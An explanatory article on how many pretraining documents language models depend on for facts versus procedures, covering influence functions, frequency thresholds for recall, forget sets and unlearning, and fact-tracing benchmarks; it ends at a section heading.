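# How Many Training Documents Language Models Depend On for Facts and for Procedures

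## What does it mean to depend on few or many training documents?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers build such a model mainly through pretraining, in which an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights until they predict the text in a pretraining corpus well. The corpus is an enormous collection of documents, including web pages, books, forum threads and source code. After training, the model would work the same if the corpus were deleted, because whatever it learned from the documents is stored in the weights. But all the documents shaped the same weights, which contain no record of what each document contributed. Training-data attribution is any method of estimating which training documents are responsible for a model's output.

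Language models draw on at least two kinds of knowledge. In factual recall, a model outputs a specific piece of information from its weights, with no source text in the prompt. For example, when asked for the tallest mountain in the world and its height, it answers Mount Everest, 29,029 feet. Procedural knowledge is knowing how to carry out a kind of task whatever the inputs. A model uses it when it is asked for (7 − 4) × 7 and writes that 7 − 4 is 3 and that 3 × 7 is 21. Both examples come from *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of how the two differ in their training data.

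The obvious guess is that a model depends on few documents for a fact and many for a procedure. Nobody can deduce the height of Everest by reading about other mountains, so a model that knows it must have been trained on a document that gives it. A model that can do two-step sums with any small numbers has presumably learned the method from a great many worked sums, and didn't need any particular one. If the guess is right, a developer could remove a dangerous fact from a model by removing a short list of training documents, but could not remove a dangerous skill that way. Testing the guess requires defining "few" and "many" carefully, because researchers have used those words for several different measurements.

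### Influence as a question about removal

The natural way to test whether a document matters is to train one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without that document, then compare them. The difference is the document's influence, which Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write as m(θ\*(D)) − m(θ\*(D∖z)). D is the corpus, z is the document, θ\* is the weights that training produces, and m is any measurement on the finished model, such as the probability it gives to the correct height of Everest.

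Randomness in training complicates the definition. Two training runs on identical data give different models because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random. Removing a document therefore changes the distribution of possible models, and it can widen that distribution without moving the average much. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a small regression example in which the training point that most changes the average prediction is not the one that most changes the distribution. A single retraining run is therefore weak evidence about a document whose effect is small.

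Cost is the bigger obstacle, since nobody can retrain a large model once per document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They are an old technique from robust statistics, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to modern machine learning. The method changes the document's weight in training by a tiny amount, computes how the model would shift in response, and extends that shift in a straight line to full removal. The estimate is

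$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x, \theta)$$

with these ingredients:

- x is the training document, and θ is the list of the model's weights, often billions of numbers.
- L(x, θ) is the loss on the document, a measure of how badly the model predicts its tokens.
- ∇ is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. ∇L(x, θ) gives the rate at which the loss on x changes as each weight changes.
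- f(θ) is the quantity of interest, for example the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. ∇f(θ) gives the rate at which that quantity changes with each weight.
- H is the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives of the average loss over the whole corpus. It describes how sharply that loss curves as the weights move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication ends in a single number.

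The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Training lowers the loss, so extra weight on document x moves the model's parameters against the gradient ∇L, hence the minus sign. H⁻¹, which Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training points, then rescales this movement. The document can shift the parameters only slightly in directions that would worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the corpus, but much further in directions that would barely affect those predictions. Finally, ∇f converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the answer.

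If f is a log-probability, a positive score marks a document that makes the answer more likely. Some papers instead take f to be a loss, where lower is better, which flips the sign. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that Koh and Liang computed the effect of adding weight to a document, while others compute the effect of removing it, which also flips the sign.

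The scale of the scores also has to be defined. In a corpus of N documents, each document has a weight of 1/N, so removing one changes its weight by −1/N and adding a second copy changes it by +1/N. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, note that the two are equivalent for a linear estimate. On their scale, a score of 1 means one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1 nat (the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit), which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Long answers contain more information than short ones, so Ruis and colleagues divide each score by the answer's information content before comparing questions.

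These numbers are approximate. The derivation assumes that training ended at the exact minimum of the loss, but developers stop well short of that. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret their scores more narrowly, as estimates of how the model would respond if its weights had to stay near their present values. They expect the scores to miss larger changes, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network. H is also too big to compute, with a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights, so every practical method approximates it. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three such approximations by building corpora with and without a known fact or grammatical construction and training GPT-2-type models on each. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction.

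### Five things that "concentrated" can mean

Saying that an ability depends on few documents may simply mean that few documents state its content. This is a claim about the corpus, and a good text search could settle it without a model. The documents to count are the entailing documents, those that state or directly imply the fact. Their number varies enormously from fact to fact. Everest's height must appear on a vast number of pages, while the year the Beinecke Library opened, which Ruis and colleagues used as one of their questions, appears on far fewer. Even a fairly ordinary fact such as Marie Curie's birthplace may appear in dozens of differently worded articles, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. For procedures, it is hard even to define which documents to count, because a textbook page may state the formula for a slope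 while a thousand homework solutions apply it without stating it.

A different claim is that each of the documents has a large influence. This depends on the model as well as the text, since a document that states a fact clearly may have hardly any influence if forty others state it too. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented facts and varied how many documents taught each one. With one document per fact, a standard influence method ranked the right document first 70 percent of the time. With fifty per fact, only 45 percent of the right documents ranked in the top fifty. The method itself causes part of that decline. When a model already predicts a token with confidence, the usual loss has almost no gradient at that token, so the words that carry the fact can add almost nothing to the score. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of low dependence than it seems.

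"Concentrated" can also mean that the top documents hold most of the total influence, just as wealth is concentrated when a few people own most of it. This measure doesn't show how large the total is. The total is also hard to define, because many documents have negative scores. Grosse and colleagues drop these and add up the positive ones, and they call the result very crude. If thousands of scores are little more than noise that would cancel out, dropping the negative ones inflates the total and makes the top documents look less important than they are.

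Another possibility is that different questions draw on different documents. To check this, one can test whether the documents' scores for one question correlate with their scores for another. Two questions about the slope of a line might draw on the same pages of code and mathematics, while a question about Everest and one about the Beinecke Library would share almost no documents. The overlap determines whether removing the documents behind one answer would damage others. Answers that share few documents are not necessarily fragile, because each of a thousand facts could have its own thousand documents. Ruis and colleagues separately measure the size of influences, their spread across the ranking and the overlap between questions, and the results do not all support the same conclusion.

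For safety, the most important meaning of depending on few documents is that removing a small set of them would destroy the ability. This is concentrated dependence in the full sense. In diffuse dependence, very many documents support an ability and none matters much alone. Scores for single documents can mislead about groups, because a set of documents may be indispensable even when each has a modest score. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, describe a cluster of similar training points where removing all of them would change a great deal, even though removing any one would change little. They built 1,700 groups in each of five datasets, from 0.25 to 25 percent of the training points, and retrained simple classifiers without each group. Summed influence scores ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99,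 but usually understated the effect of removing them.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, measure dependence in this last sense as the size of the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction. They studied simple text classifiers. For film reviews classified by their word counts, their algorithm found such a set in 78 percent of test cases, with an average size of 151 examples. In one case, the classifier had wrongly marked a favourable review as negative, and removing a single hostile review that also mentioned sex and drugs would have corrected the error. For graded essays, the algorithm found a set in only about one case in ten. Yang and colleagues add that several distinct sets may each be enough to flip the same prediction, in which case no single set of documents is uniquely responsible for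 it.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these meanings differ. Suppose a model has a 90 percent probability of answering a question correctly, and that influences, measured in nats, are additive.

| Ability | Documents and their influence | Total influence | Share held by the top 10 | Probability of a right answer without the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 0.5 and 10,000 at 0.0001 | 6 | 83% | 0.6% |
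| B | 100,000 at 0.00006 | 6 | 0.01% | 89.9% |
| C | 10 at 0.05 and 10,000 at 0.00001 | 0.6 | 83% | 55% |

Abilities A and B each have a total of 6 nats. In A, ten documents contribute 5 of those nats, and removing them nearly eliminates the ability. In B, the ten most influential documents contribute 0.0006 nats between them, and removing them has no noticeable effect. Damaging B as much as A would require finding and removing more than 83,000 documents.

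Ability C is A with every value divided by ten, so each document matters a tenth as much but the top-ten share is the same. A short list of deletions works on A but not on C, where the model is still right more than half the time afterward. Even deleting all 10,010 documents would leave it right 49 percent of the time. The share alone doesn't show this difference, because it leaves out how large the total influence is. Grosse and colleagues found real answers that resemble C, in which a small fraction of documents held much of the influence though no single document had much.

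The table does not cover two of the five meanings. It does not show whether A's ten documents state the answer, and with only one question there is no overlap to measure. Real influences also need not add up as they do here. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains that influences add up because of the straight-line approximation. When a model is retrained, the effects of near-duplicates overlap, and other pairs of documents have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

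### Many documents, one subject

Ability B could be removed despite depending on 100,000 documents if those documents were easy to separate from the rest of the corpus. If B is programming in Rust, the documents would be Rust code, Rust manuals and arguments about Rust, and a fairly simple classifier could find nearly all of them. If B is multiplying small numbers, they would be invoices, recipes, physics homework and sports statistics, and no filter could remove them without also removing much of the corpus. The influence figures don't capture this difference, because the distributions could be identical in both cases.

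In topic-confined dependence, as in the Rust case, many documents support the ability, and nearly all of them are recognisably about one subject. It should be a separate category from concentrated and diffuse dependence because it calls for a different remedy. Removing a short list of documents will not eliminate the ability, but pretraining data filtering, which removes the documents or tokens on a subject before training starts, might.

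Confinement is a matter of degree, and Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, offer a way to measure it. They withheld the training signal for particular skills, one of them the ability of a chess-playing model to respond when its king is in check. They then compared models that predicted everything else equally well, which separates what the skill's own examples teach from what general progress teaches. For the chess skill a simple mixture fitted the results closely:

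$$\text{odds}(f) = f \cdot \text{odds}(1) + (1 - f) \cdot \text{odds}(0)$$

Here f is the fraction of the skill's own examples that stayed in training, and the odds are the model's odds of choosing a legal escape over a move that leaves the king in check. The term odds(0) is the value for a model trained on none of those examples, so it measures what the rest of the corpus contributes. If the model could learn the skill only from those examples, odds(0) would be zero.

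The model trained without the examples had odds above zero. They were about 13 percent of the odds of the model trained with the examples early in training, and about 1.4 percent later. General progress raised the odds for both models, but much faster for the one that had the examples. By this measure, the skill depended more on its own examples as the models improved.

The same work suggests that some parts of a skill can depend on a narrow set of documents while other parts can be learned from many. Marosi and Antal also trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs. When such a model faced its first check, and the comparison covered only the legal replies, it gave the human player's move the top rank in 65 to 68 percent of games, against 68 to 71 percent for models with complete training. It had evidently learned to choose good moves from ordinary chess. It was less reliable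 at distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones. Given pairs of positions in which the same two moves swap legality, it preferred the legal move both times in 65 to 78 percent of pairs, against 93 to 97 percent for the fully trained models. Filtering out checks therefore weakened the model's ability to follow the rule much more than its ability to choose among legal moves. A hazardous skill might divide in the same way, with some steps that only specialist documents teach and others that any chemistry or programming text would teach, though a chess model is weak evidence for that.

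### The two jobs of a forget set

People who try to make a model lose an ability usually start with a forget set, the documents or examples chosen to represent what the model should no longer know. The term is used for sets that serve two different purposes.

One job is to list the training documents to leave out. The developer either filters them out before training or applies unlearning afterward, which changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned the content of those documents, called the forget set. The standard for success is clear, at least in theory. The resulting model should be indistinguishable from one trained on everything else. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this goal.

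The other job is to supply examples that drive an unlearning update. An algorithm adjusts the finished model's weights to make the examples less probable, or scrambles the model's internal activity whenever it processes them, in the hope that the damage will spread to everything similar. The examples need not be complete or have appeared in the corpus. The update succeeds if the model stops giving certain answers, and choosing those answers is a policy decision. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model made to forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or a good deal of general chemistry as well. They place WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on proxy knowledge for biological, chemical and cyber hazards, in this category.

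A list of documents to leave out of training must be nearly complete, because the model can learn the same thing from any copy or paraphrase left in the corpus. Compiling such a list is feasible when dependence is concentrated, laborious but conceivable when it is confined to a topic, and infeasible when it is diffuse. The set of examples used to update a model so that it forgets an ability can be small even when the ability depends on a hundred thousand documents, since the examples only need to identify the ability, not its sources. However, the ability may remain in the model after the update. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which a little further training, or merely storing the weights at lower numerical precision, restored supposedly forgotten material.

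Both standards are hard to apply to procedures. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on another system's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If its developer then makes it refuse those particular problems, it can pass a test of forgetting and keep all the skill it gained from them. The stricter standard prevents this, but it requires only that the model match one trained without the listed documents. If the rest of the corpus would have taught the same skill anyway, the model can meet that standard without losing any of the skill.

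## How does recall of a fact depend on how often it appears in training?

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the documents relevant to particular facts in the training data of real models and compared the counts with how well the models answered questions about those facts. The same fact can be worded in many ways, so the researchers searched for pairs of names instead of sentences. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" the pair is Dante and Florence, and any document that mentions both counts as relevant.

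The researchers ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database of people, places and things, over 2.1 terabytes of text. This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The text included the English part of the training corpus for BLOOM, an open family of models from 2022 with up to 176 billion parameters. The questions came from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and the models had to answer them without any source text.

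The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25 percent of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant training documents, and more than 55 percent of those that had around 10,000. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, since people who had the source text did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents. The fame of the name in the question or the answer doesn't explain it either. When the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy did not correlate with the number of documents that mentioned only one of them.

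A forget set for a fact with ten relevant documents needs to list only those ten, but the model fails to state such a fact three times out of four. The model has a better than even chance of knowing a fact with 10,000 relevant documents, but the list for that fact is a thousand times longer. Most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so a typical piece of trivia needs a long list.

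These counts overstate how many documents entail the fact. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions and, for each, read one randomly chosen document that had been counted as relevant. A third of the documents contained enough to answer the question. Another 27 percent had useful but insufficient information, such as who designed the Chrysler Building but not that it was the world's tallest brick building in 1930. The remaining 40 percent had nothing relevant. A count of 10,000 therefore means perhaps 3,300 documents that state the fact, and a developer who deleted documents by name pair would remove about two that don't state it for each one that does.

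Name searches also miss documents. A page about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labelled such mentions throughout English Wikipedia and trained twelve open models of up to a billion parameters on it. Its index of these mentions retrieved more correct mentions than plain name searches did for 66 to 80 percent of the entities tested. Adding known aliases to a name search made it worse, because "Buffalo" also matches the city and the animal. The precision of one such search fell to 27 percent as it returned more results.

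The better counts confirmed the older finding. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one, and better than Wikipedia page views, which researchers often use as a stand-in for frequency. With a weaker count, the relationship can disappear. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much worse OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, then answered questions about them. The average frequency of the original names in the model's training data had no clear relation to the drop in performance (a correlation of −0.10, with an interval that includes zero). The model was given a document to read with each question, though, so this was not a test of pure factual recall.

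### What the retraining test removed

The evidence so far is correlational. To test causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of filtered web text. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), sampled 100 questions from each group, deleted every document relevant to any of them, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did about equally badly on questions that had few.

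The deletions removed about 30 percent of C4, which is a very large share to remove to make a model forget the answers to hundreds of trivia questions. Nearly all of the deleted text must have come from the top bands, since each band's questions have roughly ten times as many documents as those in the band below. The deleted text also included irrelevant documents. If only a third of it stated an answer, as in the hand check, a perfect filter would have removed about a tenth of C4. It might have removed even less, because very common names must often appear together for reasons unrelated to the question.

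The test doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the documents, because the second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps and was slightly worse at everything. Kandpal and colleagues respond by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a model with less training would do worse on those questions too. A third model, trained after deleting the same amount of text at random, would have separated the effect of losing those documents from the effect of training less.

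The other weakness matters more for the hypothesis of concentrated dependence. Accuracy on the rare questions barely dropped because the first model had answered almost none of them correctly. So the experiment doesn't show whether a model that knows a rare fact would lose it if the few documents about it were removed. Testing this would require a sample of rare questions that the first model had answered correctly.

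### How repetition builds a memory

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learned individual facts. They wrote 120 passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars, and added them to the continued training of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its data and intermediate versions. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased differently each time. After every step, the researchers measured the log-probability that the model gave to the correct ending of test sentences about each passage.

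Each exposure raised the log-probability almost at once. It then sank as training moved on to other text, until the next exposure raised it again. A model comes to state a fact when these gains build up faster than they fade. The fading followed a simple rule:

$$\Delta R \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

R is the share of the gain that survives, t₁ and t₂ are training steps since the gain peaked, and a is the rate of forgetting. For passages repeated word for word, a was about 0.25 in the OLMo-7B checkpoint trained on 500 billion tokens, so each tenfold increase in elapsed steps erased a quarter of the gain. Gains from paraphrased passages usually faded a little more slowly. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one, but neither gained more per exposure later in training than earlier.

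If the line continues, the gain eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues call the interval at which this happens the learnability threshold. If a fact recurs only at longer intervals, its gains would never accumulate, however long training lasted. For OLMo-7B, they estimate the threshold at about 70 billion to just over a trillion tokens, depending on the kind of test and the stage of training. With a threshold of 100 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear about 150 times in a 15-trillion-token corpus, the size Meta used for Llama 3. This is only a rough guide, because they tracked forgetting for about 6 billion tokens and extrapolated the rest.

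In this account, recall depends on how often a fact appears relative to everything else in the corpus. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by inserting book passages, invented biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and training models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on them. It randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so differences in what the models remembered must come from the number of copies. On nearly every test, models trained on the larger corpus remembered texts less well than models trained on the smaller one with the same number of copies.

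Recall also depended on when the copies appeared. When all of them fell in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had no measurable memory of them. When they all fell in the last quarter, it remembered more than a model that had seen them spread evenly throughout training. The early copies were followed by 75 billion tokens of further training, which is within the range Chang and colleagues estimate it takes for a model of that size to forget.

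How often a fact appears doesn't fully determine whether a model recalls it. Gottesman and colleagues checked their largest model every 20,000 steps and found that it had learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times since the last check, and lost some that had appeared more than 1,000 times. Wording may be one reason, since the very frequent facts that the model got right tended to come from passages that explicitly named both of the things each fact connects. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) follows facts through about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. Because models gain facts and lose them again, it treats recall as a function of the number of encounters and doesn't look for a single moment of learning.

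### How much fits, and how often it has to appear

Repetition also affects how many facts a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and calculated how many bits each model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, in varied wording, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. A birth date in these biographies is one of 67,200 possibilities, so storing it takes about 16 bits. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could store about 12 million birth dates after 1,000 exposures to each, and about 6 million after 100.

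Those models had nothing else to learn. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, storage at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20, which leaves the same model room for about 300,000 birth dates. With more exposures the loss shrank quickly:

| Exposures per fact, with junk | Storage compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times less |
| 300 | 3 times less |
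| 600 | 1.5 times less |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times less |

In the table, cutting the exposures by two-thirds, from 300 to 100, reduces what the model stores by almost 85 percent. As exposures are removed from a mixed corpus, later removals therefore lose more knowledge than earlier ones.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that recall can drop abruptly as facts make up less of the training data. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30 percent of the mixture or less, but got 80 percent of the details right when they made up 40 percent. More training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20 percent, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing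 each biography about 3,000 times, and neither did the 410-million-parameter model after about 200. They found similar thresholds when they replaced the biographies with worked examples of finding a line's slope, so the effect isn't limited to facts.

Their explanation treats the model as someone packing a bag of fixed size. Storing one more bit of a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often that fact comes up, which gives a benefit of f, its frequency in the corpus. Spending the same bit on general web text lowers the loss too, but by less and less as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as M to the power −α, the benefit of one more bit falls as M to the power −(α + 1). Training to the lowest loss stores a fact only when f is the larger benefit, so the threshold is

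$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

To check this, Gu and colleagues varied how often different groups of people appeared in one corpus and looked for the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80 percent. They repeated this for models of several sizes. The fitted exponent was 1.15, compared with a predicted 1.28. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about fourteen times rarer.

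The threshold for real facts also fell with model size in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, but it fell at different rates in each family, and Gu and colleagues had to use Wikipedia page views in place of true frequencies. They expect the cliffs to be less visible in real corpora, where facts vary in difficulty and each may have its own threshold.

Model size explains part of an apparent conflict in this evidence. Gu and colleagues' small models learned nothing from thousands of exposures, yet Wei and colleagues' models trained on 100 billion tokens did better on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things, after seeing a single copy of each question and its answer. The larger of Wei and colleagues' models has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Gu and colleagues' smallest. The tests also differ, since Wei and colleagues asked the exact questions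 they had inserted, while Gu and colleagues shuffled the sentences and changed the templates at every exposure.

### Rare facts are easy to remove, if the model knows them

A fact with few supporting documents is the easiest kind to remove, but it is also the least likely to need removing, because the model is less likely to have learned it. Rare facts are also easier to remove after training. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), unlearning worked better on infrequent facts than on frequent ones, both in GPT-2 models trained on fake biographies and in OLMo-7B. A short forget set would therefore work well on a small model but make little difference, because the model knows so few of the facts that a short list could remove.

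Larger models recall rare facts better, but Kandpal and colleagues doubted that scale would solve the problem soon. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extrapolating that line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy.

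Later work supports the general shape of that line. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, and newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. Even the largest could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

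Li also describes how models came to recall an obscure set of facts, the idiosyncratic Chinese titles of the challenges in a Chinese university's annual hacking contest. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but produced made-up titles. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated how far size makes up for rarity. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad ones to some with fewer than 50 publications, and checked the answers automatically against bibliographic databases. For the 16 models with a conventional design and a known size, they fitted

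$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Quality is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of each reference was real. P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the other three letters are fitted constants. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60 percent of the variation in quality, and 74 to 94 percent within a single family of models.

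On the steep part of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while ten times as many works on the topic (S) raised it by about 0.08 across families. A tenfold larger model thus made up for a topic having several hundred times fewer works, compared with a factor of fourteen in Gu and colleagues' experiment. The difference probably arises because S counts all works on a topic, and new papers mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. S can therefore rise a hundredfold while any given reference becomes only slightly more common.

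Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make the largest revision to the older picture in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. An ordinary test doesn't distinguish whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can recall the fact when asked, so they tested the two separately. To test storage, they gave the model a Wikipedia passage that stops just before the fact and checked whether the model could supply it. To test recall, they asked four plain questions, two in each direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first show and which band played its first show at that club.

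GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the 2,150 facts tested. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited fifth. Recall differed far more, as the model could state 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones. Letting it reason before answering raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. Smaller models still fail to store many facts. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85 percent of them, compared with 23 percent for the version with 27 billion.

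So a wrong answer is poor evidence that a fact is absent from a model's weights. BLOOM's weights may have contained some of the rare facts it missed. Similarly, a model that fails a plain question after its developer has removed some documents may still answer correctly if it can reason first or is given a helpful lead-in.

However, these results don't show that frontier models learn facts from a handful of documents. A page that few people visit may have copies and summaries all over the web, and outsiders can't count them because the companies don't publish their corpora. Some answers may also be guessable from the lead-in, about 100 words of the original article, although the test's designers tried to exclude such facts. Still, if large models have stored nearly all the rare facts on Wikipedia, they contain much more that a short forget set could remove than BLOOM did.

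### Removing most of the copies

Given these thresholds, a list of documents to leave out of training might work even if it is incomplete, because the model may learn nothing from a few leftover copies.

In the most encouraging result, a side experiment, Gu and colleagues took the 410-million-parameter model that had learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies and trained it again on a random part of them. They kept the biographies' total share of the corpus the same, so each remaining biography appeared more often. With 56.25 percent of the biographies, the model got 39.8 percent of all the details right. With 62.5 percent, which made each biography appear 10 percent less often, it got almost none right. A filter that caught one copy in ten might therefore be enough to keep a model from learning a fact just above the threshold.

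Most facts that a large model knows well probably appear far more often than the threshold. If the threshold is the 150 appearances estimated earlier for a 15-trillion-token corpus, a filter would have to catch 85 percent of the documents behind a fact that appears 1,000 times, 98.5 percent for 10,000 appearances, and 99.85 percent for 100,000. Filtering looks even harder on Kandpal and colleagues' curve. Going from 10,000 relevant documents to ten means removing 99.9 percent of them, and BLOOM still answered a quarter of the questions that had only ten. The curve compares different questions, so it is a rough guide to how deleting documents would affect any one of them.

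Wei and colleagues tested this more directly by inserting invented biographies at random into a model's training data. Their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, filled in missing details of a biography with close to 100 percent accuracy after 16 copies when the prompt supplied the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name. Cutting 256 copies to 16 would remove 94 percent of the documents but leave the ability to fill in missing details from context almost intact. Partial removal might therefore prevent the model from answering a casual question, but not from supplying the fact to someone who already knows most of the surrounding facts. This would protect a hazardous fact poorly, since the people most able to use it are likely to know its context.

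The copies that a filter misses will also tend to be the ones with unusual wording or indirect references. Gottesman and colleagues' results suggest that a model learns less from indirect references, but it may learn more from varied wording. When there were many copies of each biography, Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model answered name-only questions better after training on paraphrases than after training on exact duplicates. Removing the duplicates and leaving the paraphrases could thus reduce recall of a fact less than the number of deleted documents suggests.

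Wei and colleagues also recommend weakening a memory by enlarging the rest of the corpus or by placing sensitive text early in training. Developers can place text early only if they have found it, and deleting it is then simpler, though early placement could suit documents that are too useful to delete. Enlarging the corpus works on copies that nobody has found.

A developer can't easily find out in advance whether a partial removal will be enough. Training a small model on the filtered corpus is an unreliable test because the threshold falls as models grow, so a large model may learn the fact from leftover copies that are too few for the small one. Gu and colleagues give a similar warning about using small models to choose training data. By their exponent, the threshold for a 70-billion-parameter model would be about 200 times lower than for a 700-million-parameter test model, although this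 extrapolates well beyond the model sizes they measured.

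## Can the documents behind a known fact be found?

A developer who wants to leave out the documents behind a fact has to find them first. The name searches that Kandpal and colleagues used return documents that mention a fact's subject and answer, but they don't show which of those documents the model learned the fact from. Fact tracing tries to identify these sources. Given a fact that a model can state and a pool of candidate training documents, it scores each document, and the true sources should rank highest. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) defined the task and built a benchmark for it.

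A benchmark needs known answers, but nobody knows which pretraining documents taught a model a particular fact. Akyürek and colleagues therefore taught a model new facts by fine-tuning mT5, a pretrained multilingual model, on Wikipedia sentences from T-REx, a dataset that labels the facts each sentence states. They kept the questions that mT5 failed before fine-tuning and answered correctly afterward. The true sources for each question are the training examples that state the fact. Each question had 83 of these on average, counting several versions of the same sentence with different words blanked out.

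Scoring all 1.5 million examples for every question would have taken too much computation, so each question had a small pool containing its true sources and 300 distractors: the 100 best keyword matches, 100 random examples with the same answer, and 100 random examples of any kind. Results were measured by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score over all questions. A question scores 1 if the highest-ranked true source comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on.

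BM25, the simplest method in the comparison, scored highest at 0.776, although it uses no information about the model. It is a standard keyword-search formula that counts the words a document shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. TracIn, which multiplies the gradient of a training example by the gradient of the question at several points in training and adds up the products, scored 0.486. Comparing the model's internal activations on the training example and the question scored 0.643.

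The order reversed on invented facts about numbered entities, where TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 0.877. The entities' names changed form between documents ("4-entity", "entity-IV"), which made keywords less useful. Akyürek and colleagues suggest two reasons why real facts were harder. One is what they call saturation: mT5's pretraining had included all of Wikipedia, so the model may have half known the "new" facts already, in which case fine-tuning on them would produce little learning and only weak gradients. The influence may also have been spread over many similar pretraining sentences, each with a weak signal.

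### TrackStar, step by step

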